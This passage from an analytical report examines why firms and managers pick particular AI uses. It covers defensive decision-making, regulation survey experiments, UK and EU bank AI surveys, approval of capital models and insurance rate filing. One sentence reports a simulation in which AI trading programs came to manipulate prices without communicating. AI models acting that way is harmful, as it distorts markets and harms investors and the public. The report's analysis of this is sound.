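This would matter little if b were negligible in practice. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration about *defensive decisions*, in which a manager passes over the best option for the organization and chooses one that offers more personal protection. On average, the managers reported that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions of the past year had a defensive component. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive.

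In one example, a manager hired an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, although an external candidate seemed better. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the managers' examples, and giving in to superiors for another 19%. Most managers did not regard legal consequences as an important cause, unlike most doctors who order unnecessary tests. If this holds for AI, much of b comes from colleagues and bosses, and lighter regulation would remove only part of it.

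Defensive decisions were less common in teams that treated failure as something to learn from (a correlation of −0.31), but the survey cannot show that this attitude was the cause. The true rates of defensive decisions could be higher than reported, because some managers may have been unwilling to admit to them and bosses who expected embarrassing answers may not have passed on the survey invitation.

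A later experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues presented scenarios to 315 managers in one large organization. Managers made more defensive choices when it both felt unsafe to admit mistakes in the team and the leader did not seem authentic. An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues add that job insecurity makes defensive decisions more likely.

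These results support the part of the model about blame, since many managers evidently accept a worse result for the organization to protect themselves. They do not show that managers prefer explainable systems. The best option for an organization is also not always the safest one for the public. For example, a manager who rejects a profitable but dangerous loan model to avoid blame also protects the applicants.

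The German researchers recommend rewarding managers for following a good decision process, because managers cannot control how an uncertain decision turns out. For AI, the effect would depend on how the firm defines a good process. A manager who picks the safer but harder-to-explain use can defend that choice if the firm wants managers to weigh the best evidence of harm, but is worse off than before if it wants them to be able to explain every output.

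### What managers said after reading about regulation

Two studies concern AI directly. The larger, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), is a randomized survey experiment conducted in August 2019 with 1,245 US managers at healthcare, transportation and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. Random assignment matters because managers' views of risk and of regulation are already related. *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), for instance, found that Danish firms that saw risks in AI were more likely to support regulating it.

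All the managers first read a paragraph about the benefits of adopting AI early. The control group then read that managers need to think about strategy, explainability, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation. The other managers read one of four texts instead:

- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make firms disclose how they built their AI and report its effects to a government agency.
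- The approach of the agency responsible for their own industry.
- Existing law, including liability for negligent use of AI and for discrimination in hiring.
- California's new data privacy law.

The managers then reported how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year, from zero to ten or more, and how important they considered several ethical issues. The average was 3.4 processes. The table compares each group with the control group, adjusting for manager and firm characteristics.

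| Text | Processes in which managers would adopt AI | Importance of safety | Importance of transparency and explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | −0.55 | Higher | No clear change |
| Industry's own agency | −0.39 (not statistically significant) | Higher | Higher |
| Existing law | −0.62 | Higher | Slightly higher (weak evidence) |
| Data privacy law | −0.44 | Higher | No clear change |

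The text about the Act reduced intended adoption by about 16% of the average, and the one about existing law by about 18%. Both made managers want to spend a larger share of their AI budget on strategy. Among managers who read about the Act, that share rose by three percentage points, and there was some sign that money for training employees fell. The reduction in adoption was concentrated in firms with less than $10 million in revenue. Retail managers cut their adoption plans by roughly a quarter whichever text they read, while transportation managers did not cut theirs significantly after reading any of them.

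The industry results need careful interpretation because the agencies' approaches differed. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration would examine AI products before sale, while transportation managers read that their agency wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation, which posed little threat. An average across such different texts is weak evidence of whether regulation by a specialized agency is gentler than a general law.

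The last two columns show that concern for safety rose in all four groups, while the text about mandatory disclosure did not clearly raise concern for explainability. If the prospect of oversight made managers think about explanations at the expense of harm, we would expect concern for explainability to rise most, so this result counts against a simple version of the selection claim. It is weaker evidence about behavior, because managers could call safety important in a survey that took seven minutes on average without having to act on it.

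The experiment also cannot separate b from q. The text about the Act is mostly about firms having to explain themselves, while the text about existing law is mostly about firms having to pay for harm. Both reduced adoption, and the difference between their effects was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues counted processes but did not ask which ones managers would drop. A manager who went from four processes to three might have dropped the most obscure use, the most harmful one or the least profitable. The blame-and-harm model also omits an option these managers had, adopting no AI for the task. That option is safer only if the people doing the work instead would cause less harm than the AI.

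The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), reports the same trade-off between ethical concern and intent to adopt. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* suggests that managers respond to safety because accidents are concrete and easier to measure than bias or explainability. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, the analogy with Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers fails for accidents, though it may still hold for harms that are scattered or slow to appear.

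### How finance professionals rank explainability

The other study is smaller but bears more directly on the manager's choice. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, including developers, executives and project managers. In the interviews, held between April and November 2025, they asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to justify the ranking. They used the rankings to prompt discussion and published no statistics on them.

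Most participants treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system must meet before anyone considers it. Some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding then decided whether colleagues would use the system. "If I cannot communicate what I'm doing," one developer said, "no one will consume it." He had shown a business team charts of how much each factor contributed to a credit model's scores. The team was used to regression coefficients and could not follow the charts, so he sorted the results into simple verbal categories.

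Firms often had to make their AI explainable to comply with regulation. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that firms would not get approval otherwise, and two participants from one bank said that European regulators did not allow black-box models in decision-making. By contrast, a developer described a project in Asia that scored customers on unusual data, such as how often they used cash machines. It increased the bank's credit card base by 40% while staying within the bank's risk appetite. Another participant said that regulators in a market with weaker oversight seldom asked how a model worked.

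This is consistent with b being high where supervisors ask questions and low where they don't. But the contrast rests on a few people's recollections, and the countries differ in many ways besides regulation. Most participants worked for European institutions, and their accounts may leave out projects that firms quietly abandoned.

A larger problem is that the five items did not include harm. Accuracy comes closest, but a highly accurate model can still do great damage with each rare mistake, and staying within a bank's risk appetite protects the bank first. Evite and colleagues therefore show that explainability influences adoption, which supports the weak form of the selection claim, but they do not show how much safety people would give up for explainability.

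Researchers could test this more directly by asking managers to choose between pairs of hypothetical uses, stating the expected harm of each use and how well staff could explain that use, and varying the share of the harm the firm pays for. If managers moved to the safer use as that share rose, researchers could estimate the share at which they switch instead of assuming it.

### What would reverse the prediction

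In the example, the manager at q = 0.5 picks the more harmful use. The manager would choose B instead if q rose above 2/3 or if the difference in blame were small enough. For instance, if a more forgiving risk committee cut B's blame from 3 to 2, the switching point would fall to 1/3, which is below the manager's q.

The prediction also fails if explaining a system makes it safer. Staff who can follow a model's reasoning may catch its mistakes before they harm customers. If this reduced A's expected harm from 5 to 2, A would be as safe as B.

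Overseers could also change what managers must be able to explain. Suppose a supervisor asked how many customers the system had harmed in the past year and how the bank knew, instead of asking how the system produced each output. The team behind an opaque but well-tested summarizer could answer by comparing a sample of summaries with the original complaints. The loan model's team would have more trouble, because it cannot count wrongful refusals. If this difficulty gave the loan model the higher b as well as the higher h, the manager would choose the summarizer at any value of q.

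## Where do firms use AI, and what reasons do they give?

The most detailed recent count of what firms do with AI covers UK finance. On October 26, 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the industry, with answers from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of them used AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, which asked about agents, 80% had deployed them, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement.

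Caution about harm, a preference for legibility, and cost saving would each explain most of the survey's figures equally well, as they would a count of low-risk uses. A few figures fit one explanation better than the others.

### How much firms let agents do

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
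| Act with some autonomy but get human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The most common agents help staff with office work or write code. Only 16% of the 105 firms used agents for automated communication with customers, though 34% either did so or planned to within the coming year. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive actions such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

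JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest firms, also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying *Financial Times* reporting. The article also describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs that traded with one another could gradually come to manipulate prices without communicating.

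The table ranks agents by autonomy, which affects both harm and legibility. An agent that follows predefined rules can do less unexpected damage than one that plans its own actions, and it is also easier to explain. Payments also involve both concerns, because paying the wrong person loses money and is awkward to account for. A more useful survey question would be whether firms let an agent whose decisions are hard to explain make very small payments, such as refunds of up to £10. Firms that worried mainly about harm might allow it, while firms that worried mainly about explanations would still hesitate.

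### More systems, but few important ones

In the 2024 edition of the Bank of England's survey, which 118 firms answered, firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. By 2026 the high-materiality share had fallen to about 7%, though Wraight notes that the number of high-materiality systems was higher than in 2024. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled. The share fell because firms reported many more systems of low or medium materiality, and operations and IT grew from about 22% of the total to about 31%.

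Much of the growth was in technology that is hard to explain, so firms were not avoiding such systems. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. The closest figure for 2024 is 17% for foundation models, an overlapping but not identical category, so the exact growth is unclear.

Firms may still have confined foundation models to minor jobs, since in 2024 they rated a larger share of foundation-model uses than of other AI uses as low in materiality. They rated 12% of foundation-model uses as high in materiality, and the published shares imply about 17% for other AI uses. The difference could equally come from caution about harm, since an unpredictable model is more dangerous in an important job, or from legibility, since important jobs attract the most questions. But the difference is modest, and firms did use foundation models in some important jobs.

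The areas where firms put AI to important use fit the legibility explanation slightly better than they fit caution about harm. High-materiality uses in 2024 were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. Mistakes there can leave people without insurance cover or access to their money, but supervisors have long examined statistical models in these areas. A firm that cared only about avoiding harm to customers might have started elsewhere. But these areas also have plenty of data and money at stake, so profit would explain the pattern just as well.

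Firms could also use complicated models and still provide explanations. Gradient boosting was the most popular type of model in 2024, with 32% of uses. It adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. People can't read such a model directly, as they can a scorecard. But 81% of firms that used AI applied some explainability method, and more than half applied at least three. Most used feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their influence, or Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs by trying every combination of them. If managers had just preferred models that overseers can read, we would expect scorecards and other linear models to lead the list. Many seem to have picked a stronger model and then applied a method to explain it. The survey did not measure how many would have dropped the model if no explanation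 had been available.

Comparisons between the two editions are unreliable, partly because, as the regulators caution, the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. The ten firms with the most systems, about 5% of the sample, also account for 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer. If a few of those ten firms had begun to list every AI assistant for staff separately, the high-materiality share would have dropped even if firms' use of AI had not changed.

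Firms also have reasons to report more or less AI than they use. Oliver Wyman (2025), a consultancy's summary of a roundtable on the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, SS1/23, described continuing debate over what counts as a model and over incentives to label systems as models, or remove that label, to manage the burden of controls. A bank that calls a tool a spreadsheet instead of a model avoids some paperwork, and may then leave the tool out of its answers.

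In 2024, 2% of AI *uses* involved fully autonomous decisions, and in 2026, 2% of *firms* had broadly autonomous agents. The two figures measure different things, so the match does not show that autonomy has stayed the same. A firm with one such agent among hundreds of systems would count fully in the 2026 figure and hardly at all in the 2024 one.

### Important systems that firms do not know well

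The figures on suppliers are harder to reconcile with a preference for legible AI. Third-party systems made up 17% of reported AI in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among high-materiality systems, the third-party share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. The 2026 figures imply a share of about 38% among all other systems. Firms therefore went from buying high-materiality systems from suppliers at almost the same rate as other systems in 2024 to buying them noticeably more often in 2026.

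Firms know less about third-party AI than about the AI they build themselves. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI they developed internally, but only 24% did of third-party AI. Instead, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. More than half (54%) had difficulty applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models, one of the most common governance problems in the survey.

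The figures count against the strong form of the selection claim, because if legibility outweighed everything else, firms would have kept their most important AI in-house, or at least bought it no more often than the rest. They also count against the view that firms are mainly cautious about harm. Forty percent of respondents rated critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to rate it that way within one to three years. Firms kept buying anyway, presumably because suppliers' products were cheaper or better than anything they could build.

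The selection claim could still hold. A supplier's certificate and a signed contract are familiar documents, so a board may find them easier to check than the test results of a model its own staff built. A purchased system would then be legible on paper to its overseers, though obscure to the people who run it. Judging by the 54% figure, such documents seem to serve model risk specialists poorly, though they might be good enough for directors. To test this, the survey would have to ask what boards read before approving a purchase.

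### Policies before launch and checks after it

Among the firms that answered the 2026 survey in full, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic system reviews and leakage testing, respectively. This gap is roughly what institutional theory would predict, especially since monitoring costs money every month and may reveal problems.

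The gap does not prove that half the firms neglect their duties, because a company whose only AI drafts internal emails may reasonably skip formal monitoring. The published shares also do not separate firms with many high-materiality systems from firms with none, so readers cannot tell whether monitoring was missing where it mattered.

Firms that monitor their AI tend to measure its performance. In 2024, 88% of firms using AI said they judged their models' effectiveness by accuracy and related measures, 74% by operational efficiency and 72% by robustness and stability. None of these criteria measures how much harm each mistake does.

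### What firms say is holding them back

Surveys that ask about obstacles come closer to showing firms' motives. In 2024, firms named the safety, security and robustness of AI models as their largest non-regulatory constraint, followed by a shortage of skilled people. Data protection and privacy was the largest regulatory constraint. In 2026, when asked about third-party AI, 40% of firms cited information security and operational resilience as a major constraint, and 34% cited limited transparency.

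Worries about things going wrong rank above worries about understanding in both rankings, which favors caution over legibility as an explanation, though a gap of six percentage points is small. Firms may also be cautious for their own sake. A cyberattack through a supplier's software hurts the bank directly, while the person hurt by a biased refusal may never complain. In 2024, firms expected AI's benefits to increase most over the next three years in operational efficiency, productivity and the cost base. A firm that wants lower costs has good reason to start with its back office, regardless of its views on explainability.

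The most direct evidence that legibility matters comes from people in the industry. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one with challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one with global systemically important banks, and one with insurers. The Bank of England (2026) reports that second-line risk functions (the internal teams that check the risks other departments take) were still cautious about AI, which might delay deployment. It gives two possible reasons for this caution, a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to be sure the firm could comprehensively demonstrate that it met supervisors' expectations.

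That wish is close to the blame term b in the manager's choice described earlier. A risk officer who holds back a system until the firm can prove compliance is responding to overseers, whether or not the system is dangerous. Several participants added that traditional model validation, which emphasizes how inputs lead to outputs, was untenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits to what a system can do. If supervisors accepted that approach, a well-tested but opaque system would become easier to defend.

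The summary does not give the number of participants who saw compliance as a driver, and participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. It also describes delay rather than a choice between uses. A risk team that takes six months over every proposal slows AI adoption without steering the firm toward legible uses.

Several participants also complained of this kind of delay, saying that data protection assessments slowed their projects. Firms that operate in several countries described the cost of satisfying different regulators. These burdens can apply to a simple scorecard that uses personal data as well as to a language model. Participants generally supported the Prudential Regulation Authority's approach, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. This is some evidence that the rules had not forced firms to give up valuable uses of opaque AI, but few bankers would attack their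 supervisor's rules at a meeting hosted by that supervisor, with observers from the FCA and the Treasury present.

### The threat of personal blame

David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee on October 15, 2025, that firms were moving into AI carefully because "somebody is on the hook through the senior managers regime" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Under that regime, a named senior manager answers for each area of a firm's business.

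Geale's explanation fits the blame model, but it does not show what managers fear being blamed for. He told the committee that "I did not understand it" is no defense, which would make a system that is hard to understand risky for a manager's career. He also said that the FCA expects senior managers to test outcomes, and that he would not expect his supervisors to look at the individual model, since they are not coders. They look at what a firm designed a product to do, what happened to customers, and which controls are in place. A manager who believed this would worry more about the harm a model did than about explaining it.

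In Geale's example of past enforcement, the FCA had acted against a high-cost, short-term credit firm that did not adequately understand its algorithm and whose outcomes were not good enough. Because the two failings occurred together, the case does not show whether the FCA would have punished a firm for using an obscure algorithm that treated borrowers well. Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had intervened over AI in particular because a firm's management did not have an adequate grasp of it, so if managers feared such action, they had no known AI precedent for it.

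His evidence is also a regulator's opinion of why regulated firms behave as they do, and he has some reason to credit the FCA's own rules. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, offered a different motive, saying that businesses were very aware of the risks flawed AI posed to their reputations and profits. Such firms would be careful even without a senior managers regime, though mainly about harms that would also hurt the firms themselves.

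Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that a firm's understanding of its AI has to be "almost full" when the risk is material but can be less complete when the risk is small. He considers AI much riskier as a trading agent than as a research assistant. If firms followed this sensible rule, they would understand their most important systems best. But the survey published a year later found that more than half of the high-materiality systems came from suppliers, and only a quarter of firms knew suppliers' AI deeply. Hall also expected quantitative and high-frequency market making to be among the fastest adopters of the newest technology. In those markets, the prospect of profit may matter more to firms than either caution or legibility.

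The session shows how easily people treat a materiality rating as a statement about safety. Mutton told the committee that firms considered roughly 70% of their AI workloads to be low in impact and materiality, and gave identity and anti-money-laundering checks as examples. (In the 2024 survey, roughly 70% was the figure for foundation models alone.) Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, then referred to the same 70% as "internal, back office" applications. But a back-office check that matters little to a bank's solvency can still freeze an innocent customer's account for weeks. The survey's definition of materiality mentioned the number of customers a model applies to, but not how badly a mistake would hurt them.

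Rusu also pointed out that avoiding AI can harm people. She said that other jurisdictions had identified credit as a high-risk use, but the FCA had seen compelling examples of customers who did better when AI was involved, including people whom lenders had previously excluded. A bank that avoids such a model looks cautious in surveys, but the people it would have accepted by using the model are worse off.

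### Patterns outside the UK

The pattern is similar worldwide. In the global survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, the most common uses that financial firms had at least begun to pilot were process automation (79%), data visualization (75%), software engineering (75%), customer support (74%), and data and knowledge management (69%). All of these are internal except customer support, which is about as common as the others.

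The use of AI in customer support fits the cost-saving explanation better than either of the other two. A support chatbot talks to the public, can give people wrong information about their money, and usually runs on a model that nobody can fully explain. Firms that put avoiding harm or being legible first would have waited to use AI there. Support also employs many people to answer similar questions, so the possible savings are large. The customer support figure includes pilots and tools that only help human staff, which may be why it is so much higher than the 16% of UK firms whose agents communicate with customers automatically.

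In the survey, 82% of fintechs used AI for customer support, compared with 67% of incumbents. Respondents in emerging and developing economies also reported more advanced deployment than those in richer countries. Closer supervision of established banks in rich countries could explain both gaps, but so could younger firms' lack of old computer systems and large call centers. The survey offers no way to separate the two explanations.

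In *Beware the gap*, published in October 2024, Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. Most uses relied on well-established techniques and supported human decisions instead of replacing them, which again fits either caution or legibility. ASIC also found that nearly half the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias, and that some firms gave less thought to AI's risks to consumers than to its risks to their business. At those firms, low-risk uses were low in risk to the firm, so the number of such uses is weak evidence of safety.

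Cost saving also has a weakness as an explanation, because few firms have saved much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives across many industries in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Firms may therefore be choosing uses for savings they hope to make, or adopting AI partly because other firms are.

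### What boards and investors like to see

Boards look at the returns from AI as well as how it works, and some benefits are much easier to show them than others. *The GenAI Divide*, which MIT's Project NANDA published in 2025, reports that sales and marketing took at least half of generative AI budgets, even though back-office projects often brought better returns. It attributes this to sales results being easy to measure. The number of product demonstrations and the speed of replies to customers feed into figures that boards already follow, while the benefit of a tool that helps the legal department avoid mistakes has no comparable measure.

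This is a kind of legibility, but of a use's benefits rather than its workings or risks. A sales chatbot can have clear results even if its model is hard to understand. If the finding is right, boards may push firms toward AI uses with visible returns while supervisors push them toward uses with good documentation, in both cases regardless of how much harm a use does.

The budget figures come from asking executives to divide a hypothetical $100 among departments, so they show stated priorities, not recorded spending. The research drew on interviews at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, who may be keener on AI than most. The figures don't contradict the finding that most common uses in finance are internal, because they cover many industries and because a bank could spend more on one marketing system than on ten cheap back-office tools combined.

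US enforcement cases show that pressure to display AI can lead some people to make false claims about using it. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over such claims, and they paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely said that it fed its clients' data into AI to choose investments. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million, with misleading investors. They alleged that workers overseas manually completed purchases that the app was supposed to make automatically.

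These firms decoupled their claims from their practice, as Meyer and Rowan described, except that the audience was investors and the accepted feature was AI itself. The cases cannot show how common such false claims are, because the authorities pursue only those they discover and can prove. They also involve young companies seeking customers or capital, not closely supervised banks. But an honest firm can face the same pressure and respond by actually deploying AI where investors will notice it. A conspicuous chatbot would satisfy investors better than an unseen improvement to a credit scorecard, even if the bank's supervisor could check the scorecard far more easily.

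## Do firms choose different models when a regulator has to approve them?

A bank can use one model to decide whether to lend to a customer and another to calculate how much capital to hold against the loan. Both models estimate how likely the customer is to default, often from the same records. In the European Union, the bank needs its supervisor's permission for the capital model but generally not for the lending model. If the bank uses a simpler technique for the capital model, differences between firms or customers cannot explain the choice, because the same bank uses both models on the same customers.

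US insurers and consumer lenders offer looser comparisons, because their regulators also look at some models more closely than others.

### How a bank gets a capital model approved

Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Some banks work out how much they need from standard percentages in the rules. Others use an *internal ratings-based model* (IRB model), which is the bank's own credit risk model, approved by its supervisor.

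An IRB model can estimate three things about a loan: the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, the share of the debt the bank would lose in a default, and the amount the borrower would owe at default. If a borrower would owe €100,000, has a 2% probability of default, and the bank would lose 40% of the debt, the expected loss is 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 = €800. A formula in the rules turns these estimates into a capital requirement that also covers losses in unusually bad years. Lower estimates reduce the capital a bank must hold, so banks have an incentive to be optimistic, which gives supervisors a reason to check the estimates.

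Banks estimate the probability of default in two steps. They first rank borrowers and group them into grades (risk differentiation), then give each grade a default rate based on a long-run average (risk quantification).

European law requires the European Central Bank to grant permission if a bank meets the legal requirements, and the guide published by the ECB (2025) explains how it judges this. The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), a report by the European Banking Authority, describes several of the requirements:

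- The bank must document how it assigns borrowers to grades, so that staff can add their own judgment.
- It must test the model on data that it did not use to build it.
- Its validation staff must challenge the model's design and assumptions.
- The ratings must play an essential role in the bank's lending and risk management. This rule is known as the use test.
- A change that significantly alters the ranking of borrowers needs new approval, and the bank cannot avoid this by splitting it into smaller changes.

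None of these rules bans machine learning, but regression meets them more easily. A simple regression gives each factor one weight, so a credit officer can see why a borrower received a poor grade and decide whether to overrule it. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees has no such weights, and if it retrains itself every month, it may change the ranking that the supervisor approved.

### Same borrowers, different techniques

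The EBA began a consultation on these problems with its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021). In its follow-up two years later, the EBA reported that most banks used some form of regression to calculate capital, and fewer used decision trees or other machine learning. Banks used machine learning mainly for fraud detection, money laundering checks, customer profiling and payment monitoring. Within credit risk, they used it mainly to decide whom to lend to.

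Lending is a much closer comparison with capital models than fraud detection is, because banks often learn of fraud within weeks, while defaults are rarer and can take years to appear. According to one *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, from a firm that had developed and validated such models, very few European banks used machine learning for regulatory purposes, but many used it to approve loans, set credit limits and monitor borrowers. The firm warned that this growing gap endangered compliance with the use test, which requires the ratings behind a bank's capital to guide its lending too.

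The capital calculation itself allows an even closer comparison. Banks often build a *challenger model* to predict the same thing as the approved model, so that staff can compare the two. The EBA says that a challenger may retrain itself freely as long as the approved rating system stays the same. In its *Response to Discussion Paper Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2022), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body for banks, described one organization that used a neural network to challenge a newly developed model of unsecured lending to individuals. AFME added that a challenger that performs significantly better would ideally replace the approved model, but that the existing guidelines make this difficult.

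| Task | Does the supervisor approve each model? | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating capital | Yes | Mostly regression |
| Challenging the capital model | No, if the approved model stays the same | Often machine learning |
| Deciding whom to lend to | Generally no | More machine learning than for capital |
| Detecting fraud | Generally no | One of the main areas for machine learning |

Banks build the challenger for the same borrowers as the approved model, with the same data and staff. Those that use machine learning in the challenger therefore have the skills and at least some suitable data, and the most obvious remaining difference between the two models is that only one needs approval. But AFME did not count how many challengers outperformed the approved model, and a bank can tolerate mistakes in a challenger that it could not in the model that sets its capital.

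Banks also have a financial reason to use machine learning in capital models. AFME cites a Bank of Spain paper estimating that XGBoost, a popular method, could reduce capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. A bank that needs €1 billion of capital against its loans would then need €124 million to €170 million less. If banks considered only profit, they would have been keener to use machine learning in these models.

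Part of that saving could come from an error, however. The advisory firm that described the gap between lending and capital models warned that a machine learning model might use the same transaction data to estimate both the probability of default and the loss after it. The two estimates could then be correlated in a way the capital formula mostly ignores, leaving the bank with too little capital. Supervisors who resist such models may therefore be preventing harm as well as protecting a familiar review process.

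### What banks said about holding back

AFME's members most often said they did not use machine learning more extensively in capital models because it was difficult to show that the models met strict regulatory requirements. They called a shortage of data a more limited constraint. AFME also said that banks generally accept a partial explanation of a machine learning model in other uses, but it did not know whether supervisors would accept one for capital models. This is unusually direct evidence that how much explanation a model needs depends on who oversees it as well as on the task.

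Uncertainty about whether the supervisor will approve a model could stop a bank from building it. Suppose a machine learning model costs €5 million to develop and would save the bank €12 million if approved. With a 40% chance of approval, the expected saving is €4.8 million, so the bank does not build it. If clearer guidance raised the chance to 60%, the expected saving would be €7.2 million and the bank would go ahead, even though the model would be no easier to understand.

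The advisory firm said most banks would not risk investing in regulatory models until they had guidance or had seen what happened to the first applicants. Several had models in development or nearly finished and were waiting to see whether they could submit them. But the firm also blamed the delay on the pandemic, a lack of skills, senior managers' limited awareness and a shortage of data that went back far enough.

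The EBA attributed the low use of machine learning in capital models "partly" to doubts about compliance. It received only 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and most of the experience they described was short. Banks that want looser rules also have an interest in blaming the current ones for the low use. Few responses mentioned using machine learning to value collateral, but supervisors in several countries believed the practice was more common than that.

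The ECB has since provided some of the guidance that banks wanted. The ECB (2025) lists machine learning among the main subjects of its revised guide to internal models and says the new section responds to the industry's requests for clarity. Under the guide, machine learning models should be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025).

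The guide makes a before-and-after test possible. If uncertainty was the main obstacle, machine learning should now spread faster in capital models than in lending models, which don't need a regulator's approval. If old data or scarce skills were the obstacle, the guide should change little. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered, suits this test because it lists AI techniques separately for 19 uses, including regulatory credit risk modeling, credit scoring and real-time fraud detection.

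Banks have deployed AI elsewhere without waiting for complete explanations. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI and that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose AI or agents in consumer-facing processes. Many of these systems detect suspicious activity or help call center staff. The EBA lists giving consumers clear explanations among the challenges.

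### A gap that broad surveys miss

Surveys by the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global trade association, do not show banks avoiding machine learning in credit risk as a whole. The IIF (2022) told the EBA that the use of machine learning in credit risk nearly doubled between its 2018 and 2019 studies. *On the risk-adjusted performance of machine learning models in credit default prediction* reports that credit scoring was the most common use of machine learning in finance in the 2019 survey of 60 institutions, and that 37% of them had it fully operational.

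The most useful IIF survey for this question is IIF and EY (2022), which compared credit risk with anti-money laundering at 43 institutions.

| | Credit risk | Anti-money laundering |
|---|---|---|
| In production | 52% | 51% |
| Pilot projects only | 25% | 31% |
| Planned | 14% | 15% |
| No plans | 9% | 3% |

Adoption was almost the same for credit risk and anti-money-laundering work. Supervisory considerations were among the four main challenges for credit risk but not for anti-money-laundering work, while explainability was a main challenge for both. Credit risk includes lending, monitoring and capital, so a bank that used machine learning to approve loans and regression to calculate capital would count as a user. The survey therefore could not detect the gap that the EBA's respondents described. The samples also differ from year to year, so the rise from 37% to 52% may not be a trend.

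### Machine learning that supervisors have approved

The need for approval is not an absolute barrier to using machine learning. Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2023* says that euro area supervisors have approved models using machine learning since 2018, including some in which machine learning performed the central task of ranking borrowers. Several Spanish banks had also proposed such models.

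Some of those banks made their models easier to interpret by adding constraints. For example, they could require the predicted probability of default to fall as income rises, regardless of the data. An analyst then knows at least one thing about how the model treats income, and the model will not learn an accidental pattern in which higher-income borrowers look riskier. Banco de España considers such constraints valuable but says they do not completely solve the black box problem.

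A constraint of this kind could make a model both more legible and safer, or it could remove a real pattern. For example, a borrower's income may rise suddenly because they took a second job when they were already in financial trouble. Supervisors would have to compare the constrained and unconstrained models on later defaults to find out which effect was larger.

The Spanish cases suggest that banks respond to the need for approval partly by changing the model, instead of choosing only between regression and no model. AFME's members similarly used machine learning to select variables for a conventional model, and one institution had put a machine learning component inside an approved rating system for companies. A survey that recorded only the final technique would miss some of these changes.

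### Insurance rates and insurance claims

US insurers commonly have to file their rates with state regulators. Some states must approve a rate before an insurer uses it, while others let the insurer use it without waiting for approval. Insurers mostly do not file the models they use for marketing or handling claims, though regulators can investigate how insurers treat customers.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, has surveyed companies in four lines of insurance. Among auto insurers, 88% used AI, planned to, or were exploring it, compared with 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. Among health insurers, 84% reported using it. About 70% of auto insurers were using or developing AI for claims, and about half were doing so for marketing and for fraud detection, but only about a quarter were for setting rates.

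We would expect this pattern if filing discouraged AI. Rate reviewers have long worked with generalized linear models, which are regression models in which each rating factor has a visible effect on the premium. The commissioners' 2020 guidance for reviewers covered these models in detail first and added questions about tree-based models later. An actuary who submits a generalized linear model can therefore predict most of the reviewer's questions.

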